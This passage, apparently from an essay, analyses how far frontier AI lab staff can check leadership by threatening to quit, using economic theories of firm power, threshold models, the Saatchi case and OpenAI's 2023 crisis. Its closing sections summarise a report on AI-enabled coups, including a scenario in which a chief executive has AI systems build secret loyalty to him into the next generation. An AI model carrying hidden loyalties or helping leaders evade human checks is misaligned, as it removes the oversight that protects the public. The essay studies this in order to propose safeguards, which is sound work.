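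The model also helps explain why directors may hear so little. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has a reason to keep information from her. OpenAI's independent directors, for example, needed evidence from insiders before they could act against Altman.

But those directors lost because they couldn't keep the staff, not because they lacked information. By November 2023 they had a 52-page memo and had made up their minds. Aghion and Tirole leave quitting out of their basic model because the boss in it never makes a choice that would leave the subordinate better off elsewhere. They note that quitting matters once the boss's preferred project could hurt the subordinate badly.

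*Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, fits this situation better. Earlier work had treated ownership as the main source of power inside a company, since the owner of a machine decides who may use it. Rajan and Zingales argue that power can also come from access to a critical resource. When a company lets an employee work with the resource, she learns skills that are useful only with it, and the company then finds it hard to do without her. A researcher who spends two years with a lab's chips and unreleased models gains power in this way without owning any of them.

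### Saatchi & Saatchi

*In Search of New Foundations* (Zingales, 2000) uses the British advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi to illustrate the problem. In 1994 its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, proposed a generous package of share options for himself. The shares had done badly for years, and the American fund managers who held 30 percent of them were furious. Shareholders voted the package down. Saatchi left, and several senior executives followed. With his brother, they started a rival agency, M&C Saatchi, which soon won some of the old agency's most important clients.

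Zingales omits that the board had removed Saatchi as chairman under pressure from the same shareholders and offered him a lesser job, which is why people often say the shareholders forced him out. Either way, the shareholders successfully used their legal rights but lost a large part of the business. Chicago Booth, the business school where Rajan and Zingales taught, notes in a retelling that the employees took the company's main asset home every day.

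The people who left did not get the decision about Saatchi reversed either, though they punished the shareholders for it. The old agency also survived, and still operates as part of the French group Publicis.

An AI researcher would find it harder to do what Saatchi did, because a frontier lab needs tens of thousands of chips and an advertising agency needs only offices and telephones. Zingales was writing about companies whose employees are valuable and whose equipment anyone can buy. He also argued that employees could leave more easily because investors had become readier to finance new companies. In a study he cites of fast-growing young American companies, 71 percent had copied or adapted an idea from the founder's previous job. Investors have financed AI researchers generously, but the $2 billion that Thinking Machines raised in 2025 buys far less computing power than OpenAI or Google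 has.

### How a threat to quit spreads

A lab with thousands of employees can usually survive losing any one of them, so a threat to quit has to come from many people at once. Each of them would rather not be the only one to make it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) examines choices like this, in which the risk of acting depends on how many others act. It assigns each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

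Suppose 100 people in a square might riot, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 were slightly more cautious and had a threshold of 2, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join.

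If a share r of people have joined so far, the share who will have joined at the next step is F(r), the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. The process stops when F(r) equals r. The result can change just as abruptly when thresholds follow a bell curve. In a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25, about four people will riot if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly all will if it is 13.

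Granovetter suggested strikes as one use of the model, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it. Resigning from a lab is similar, because an employee keeps her team if 700 colleagues leave with her but loses it if she leaves alone. At OpenAI in 2023, Greg Brockman and three senior researchers resigned first. Microsoft's job offer then lowered nearly everyone's threshold at once, and the open letter let each employee see how many others had signed.

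People give up less by signing a letter than by quitting, so fewer colleagues have to sign before they will too. The 97 percent who signed at OpenAI may not all have held the same view. Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does, and some of the signers might have accepted a new chief executive if their colleagues had.

It is just as risky to infer from employees' silence that they are content. 100 researchers could all be willing to protest as soon as one colleague did, yet stay quiet because none will go first.

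Individual resignations can also make a later mass threat less likely. Suppose that, of the original 100 people, the ten with thresholds from 0 to 9 leave quietly for other jobs. If those who remain count only their current colleagues, each of them needs at least ten others to act first, so nobody starts. This is a more precise version of Hirschman's worry that exit weakens voice. A resignation that everyone notices may have the opposite effect, as when three of Jacob Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic spoke up after he left.

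### What makes a threat strong

Directors whose staff threaten to quit have to weigh the likelihood of a walkout, and the damage it would do, against the value of the decision they would have to abandon. If the decision is worth 10 units to them and losing the staff would do 50 units of damage, they should give way once they think the chance of a walkout is more than one in five.

A threat to walk out is more credible when another employer is ready to hire everyone. For AI researchers, that employer also needs the computing power to continue their work. Fast coordination also helps, because it reassures employees that they won't be leaving alone and gives directors little time to win them back one by one.

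A walkout does more damage when the staff have scarce skills, because the lab can't quickly hire replacements. It does even more if investors side with the staff, because directors then can't count on investors' money to rebuild. Staff also have more leverage when they share a single demand, because directors then know what they must do to end the threat. If half the staff want a new chief executive and the other half want a new safety policy, giving in to one group may not keep the other.

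| Condition | OpenAI, November 2023 | Safety departures from OpenAI, 2024 | Staff protests, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready employer with computing power | Microsoft offered everyone a job | Anthropic and others hired some people individually | Rivals were hiring, but none is known to have made a group offer |
| One shared demand | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | None | Different demands about pacing, military work and dismissals |
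| Fast coordination | Nearly everyone signed within a day | People left one by one over months | More than 1,100 signed the pacing letter on its first day, but did not threaten to quit |
| Scarce skills | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI could release products without them | Yes, and many signers were senior |
| Investors on the same side | Yes | No sign of it | Little sign of it |

People with scarce skills took part in all three, so scarcity alone cannot explain why OpenAI's staff won so much more in 2023. The clearest difference is that they had somewhere to go together. Most of their managers also supported them, which made coordination much easier.

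This comparison is not a fair test of the theory, because anyone listing the conditions today already knows what happened in 2023. That crisis is also the only case where a frontier lab's staff reversed a decision of this size by threatening to leave. The Saatchi & Saatchi case suggests that investor support isn't always necessary, since the people who left damaged the company even though its biggest shareholders opposed them, but they needed very little capital to start again.

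The pace of departures seems to matter a great deal. In 2020, OpenAI lost several of the people who knew most about training large models, and it still released ChatGPT two years later. All eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders at xAI left over about two years, and he is still in charge. A researcher whom nobody could replace this month may be replaceable within a year, so ten resignations in a week endanger a lab more than ten in a year.

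People who can't make a strong threat sometimes win by embarrassing their opponents. Zingales describes how Robert Monks, an activist shareholder, lost a fight for votes at the American retailer Sears. He then paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement that named the directors and called them "non-performing assets", and they adopted all the changes he had proposed. OpenAI's 2024 retreat over its exit agreements followed much the same pattern.

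### Do employees pull a lab away from its mission?

Employees may use their power to make a lab less careful. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions against the wrong people. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from Zingales and fellow economist Oliver Hart, who used it to describe how listed companies gradually abandon their social commitments.

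Hart and Zingales were writing about takeovers. Suppose a bidder plans to raise a company's profits by polluting a river, and offers shareholders more than their shares are worth today. One shareholder would give up $1,000 to keep the river clean, but her chance of deciding the outcome is one in 100,000. Refusing the offer is therefore worth about a cent to her, so she sells, and so do others who feel the same. Directors who want to avoid a takeover may start polluting before anyone bids.

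OpenAI and Anthropic gave their ordinary shareholders little power to do this. But they also gave shares, or rights to future profits, to employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". Like shareholders, they want profits, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power. Start-ups pay people this way because they have too little cash to pay them fully in money.

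Equity also changes how much risk an employee wants the company to take. Suppose a strategy is equally likely to triple a lab's value or destroy it. An employee with $1 million of shares would end up with $1.5 million on average, while one with only a salary might lose her job and would gain nothing if the strategy succeeded. The chapter points out, however, that the risk of losing a job matters little to AI developers because other companies are so eager to hire them.

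The chapter presents OpenAI's crisis as an example, noting that the company's valuation had risen from $29 billion to about $80 billion between two sales of staff shares, but describes its account of what happened as speculative. The staff and Microsoft did overrule a board that existed to resist commercial pressure. But it isn't clear that the directors dismissed Altman over safety, and employees might have opposed the decision even without shares.

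Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that many employees with equity have since asked for more caution, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Hart and Zingales's own reasoning may help explain this. They assume that people act on their principles only when they feel responsible for the result. A shareholder with one vote in 100,000 hardly feels responsible, but an engineer who helped train a dangerous model might.

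However, these employees asked for very little that would have reduced the value of their shares. Rules that bind every lab equally need not make any one lab less profitable than its rivals, and may protect established companies. The evidence against the chapter would be stronger if staff had forced a lab to give up a large amount of money that its investors wanted. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is the closest example, but that contract was worth little to the company.

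Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard worry about the opposite danger. In a 2026 paper whose abstract LexBlog reproduces, they criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for letting self-appointed guardians of the mission overrule investors. They found only one earlier example, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it, and they think the guardians there harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. If they are right, employees who side with investors could be a useful check on a misguided board.

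*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers paying staff more shares if the lab meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But whoever measured safety would have a great deal of influence over everyone's pay. Shares also typically vest within a few years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. If a lab delayed vesting until then, researchers would probably take jobs elsewhere.

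The chapter also discusses special kinds of debt that would let a lab pay its people in cash. A lab would repay one kind only if it missed its social goals. Another kind would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, so existing shareholders would own less of the company. Both require investors who will accept lower returns, and few of those could supply the sums a frontier lab needs. The chapter concludes that a society that takes the dangers of AI seriously should not rely on private arrangements to control them.

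### Research by AI agents

Threatening to quit gives staff power over a lab only while the lab needs them. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI is now working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

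OpenAI's agents were already doing about 3.1 days of work for each day a human researcher worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace. People still decided what to work on, and an agent may run dozens of experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives more detail on what the agents can finish. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) has the main estimates.

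| Work | Share that agents completed without human help |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October, up from 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Writing the code that runs models for users | 25% |

The agents do best at monitoring training runs, which is part of the scarce craft that makes experienced researchers valuable. But noticing that an error curve looks odd is easier than knowing what to do about it. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, presumably ones they expect the agents to manage, so the success rates for all research would be lower. Even so, both estimates for longer tasks at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

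Beginners may lose their bargaining power first. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, said in July 2026 that he would choose the company's latest model over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. The article described young researchers queuing at OpenAI's conference booth and predicted that internships at the company would become scarce. If labs train fewer newcomers, experienced researchers could become scarcer for a while.

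Some researchers already want to earn what they can before AI takes over more of their work. Those who want to change a lab's behaviour also have a reason to act soon because of the narrowing window that Axios describes, though they might lose some of their last well-paid years by protesting.

The agents also give researchers more to lose by leaving for a small start-up. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. According to Udinmwen, the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, or nearly $6 million a year. Labs pay less than list prices for their own models, and their researchers can use models that nobody outside can buy. In Rajan and Zingales's terms, access to the best agents is becoming a critical resource that the lab controls. A researcher who joins another frontier lab gives up much less, so offers from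 the few big rivals may become even more important to her.

### Stock market listings

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made it easier for many of its employees to afford to leave, which should make them more willing to join a threat to quit. But they also own a lot of Anthropic shares, and a mass walkout would probably make the price fall. An employee who has $10 million of shares and expects a walkout to cut the price by 30 percent would expect to lose $3 million.

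In 2023, signing the letter protected OpenAI staff's planned share sale. Staff who demanded a slower and less profitable company would instead put the value of their shares at risk, and outside shareholders would probably oppose them. So although a listing makes it easier for one worried person to resign, it may make it harder to organise a mass threat to quit unless the company is more cautious.

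This may change as employees sell their shares. Someone who has moved most of her money into other investments needs neither the salary nor a high share price, so she is freer than almost anyone else at the company to protest, but also to retire. If the people who care least about money leave first, the lab will lose some of those most willing to start a protest, and the employees who remain will care more about the share price.

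### Larger workforces

OpenAI's workforce grew from about 770 people in November 2023 to about 4,500 by March 2026. At the cost per person that Microsoft estimated in 2023, hiring all 4,500 would cost about $146 billion. Very few companies could afford that, and their shareholders might object.

A rival wouldn't need to hire the whole workforce, however. If 300 people lead the research, an offer to them alone could cause most of the damage at a much lower cost. But the other 4,200 would have no offer and good reason to oppose the walkout, whereas Microsoft's 2023 offer covered everyone.

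Growth also changes how a protest spreads. An employee who will join only after a tenth of her colleagues have joined would have needed 77 people to go first in 2023 and would need 450 now. A larger company also employs more people in sales, recruitment and administration, who may care less about how it trains models. A protest may therefore be slower to start. But among a few hundred people, one person's hesitation can stop a protest from spreading, while a company of thousands probably has several people ready to join at each stage, so a protest there may be less likely to fail by chance.

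### When leaders need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, considers what might happen if AI systems could replace nearly all staff. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse an order. If leaders could replace those people with AI systems that obey only them, this check on their power would disappear. Strikes would achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' work, and a secret project would have no human staff to report it.

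The report applies this to AI labs as well as governments. In one of its scenarios, a leading lab builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also ask for ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The system will then carry out instructions that are legal but wrong. A chief executive might tell such systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Today many researchers would have to know about such a plan, and any of them could object.

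Forethought says that all of this would require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them, so no lab could yet dismiss its researchers and carry on. Leaders would also still depend on chip suppliers, electricity and governments. But employee power could shrink long before anyone could stage a coup, because a lab that needs only a tenth of its researchers can carry on if the rest leave.

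If AI agents take over most of a lab's research, the researchers who still direct them may become more powerful than before. Suppose 1,000 researchers share a lab's work equally. If 100 of them leave, the lab loses about a tenth of its research. If agents later do nine-tenths of the work but need 100 experts to direct them, losing those experts could stop nearly all of it. A group of 100 can also agree on a demand more easily than a group of 1,000. The experts would keep this power only until the agents could work without them.

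*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) gives another reason why automation might help workers for a while. In a well-known theory of pay, employers offer more than people could earn elsewhere so that losing the job would hurt. If a job pays $100,000 a year more than a worker's best alternative and she expects to keep it for ten years, dismissal would cost her $1 million. If she is instead training an AI system that will take over in two years, dismissal would cost her only $200,000, so the employer has to pay her considerably more to make the threat of dismissal as strong. She can also obstruct the training while still doing her job, for example by leaving out context the system needs.

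Their main example is Meta, which in April 2026 began recording employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train its AI systems, while it was cutting about a tenth of its workforce. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional, and by June Meta had scaled it back. Most of them probably had fewer outside job options than a researcher, but Meta needed their cooperation because the programme worked only if they behaved normally at their desks.

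Researchers at frontier labs may get less from this effect. Gans and Landry find that an employer can remove the workers' extra gain by promising a large enough bonus once the system is finished. Equity works similarly, since a lab that succeeds in automating its research will probably be worth far more. Many researchers also want to build such systems, so they don't need to be persuaded.

Leaders can also influence who the last experts are. A chief executive who expects to depend on 100 people has a strong incentive to keep those who agree with him, pay them extremely well and make sure a few others could take over their work, as ByteDance does with its duplicate research teams. A hundred loyal experts could be a weaker check on him than a thousand ordinary employees, even if each expert is harder to replace.

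Forethought recommends checks that do not depend on staff being able to quit. Labs could train AI systems to refuse requests to help with a coup or build in secret loyalties, let independent groups audit their models, and share their strongest capabilities with several outside organisations. For now, labs need their researchers to design and test most of these measures, so the researchers can still insist on them.
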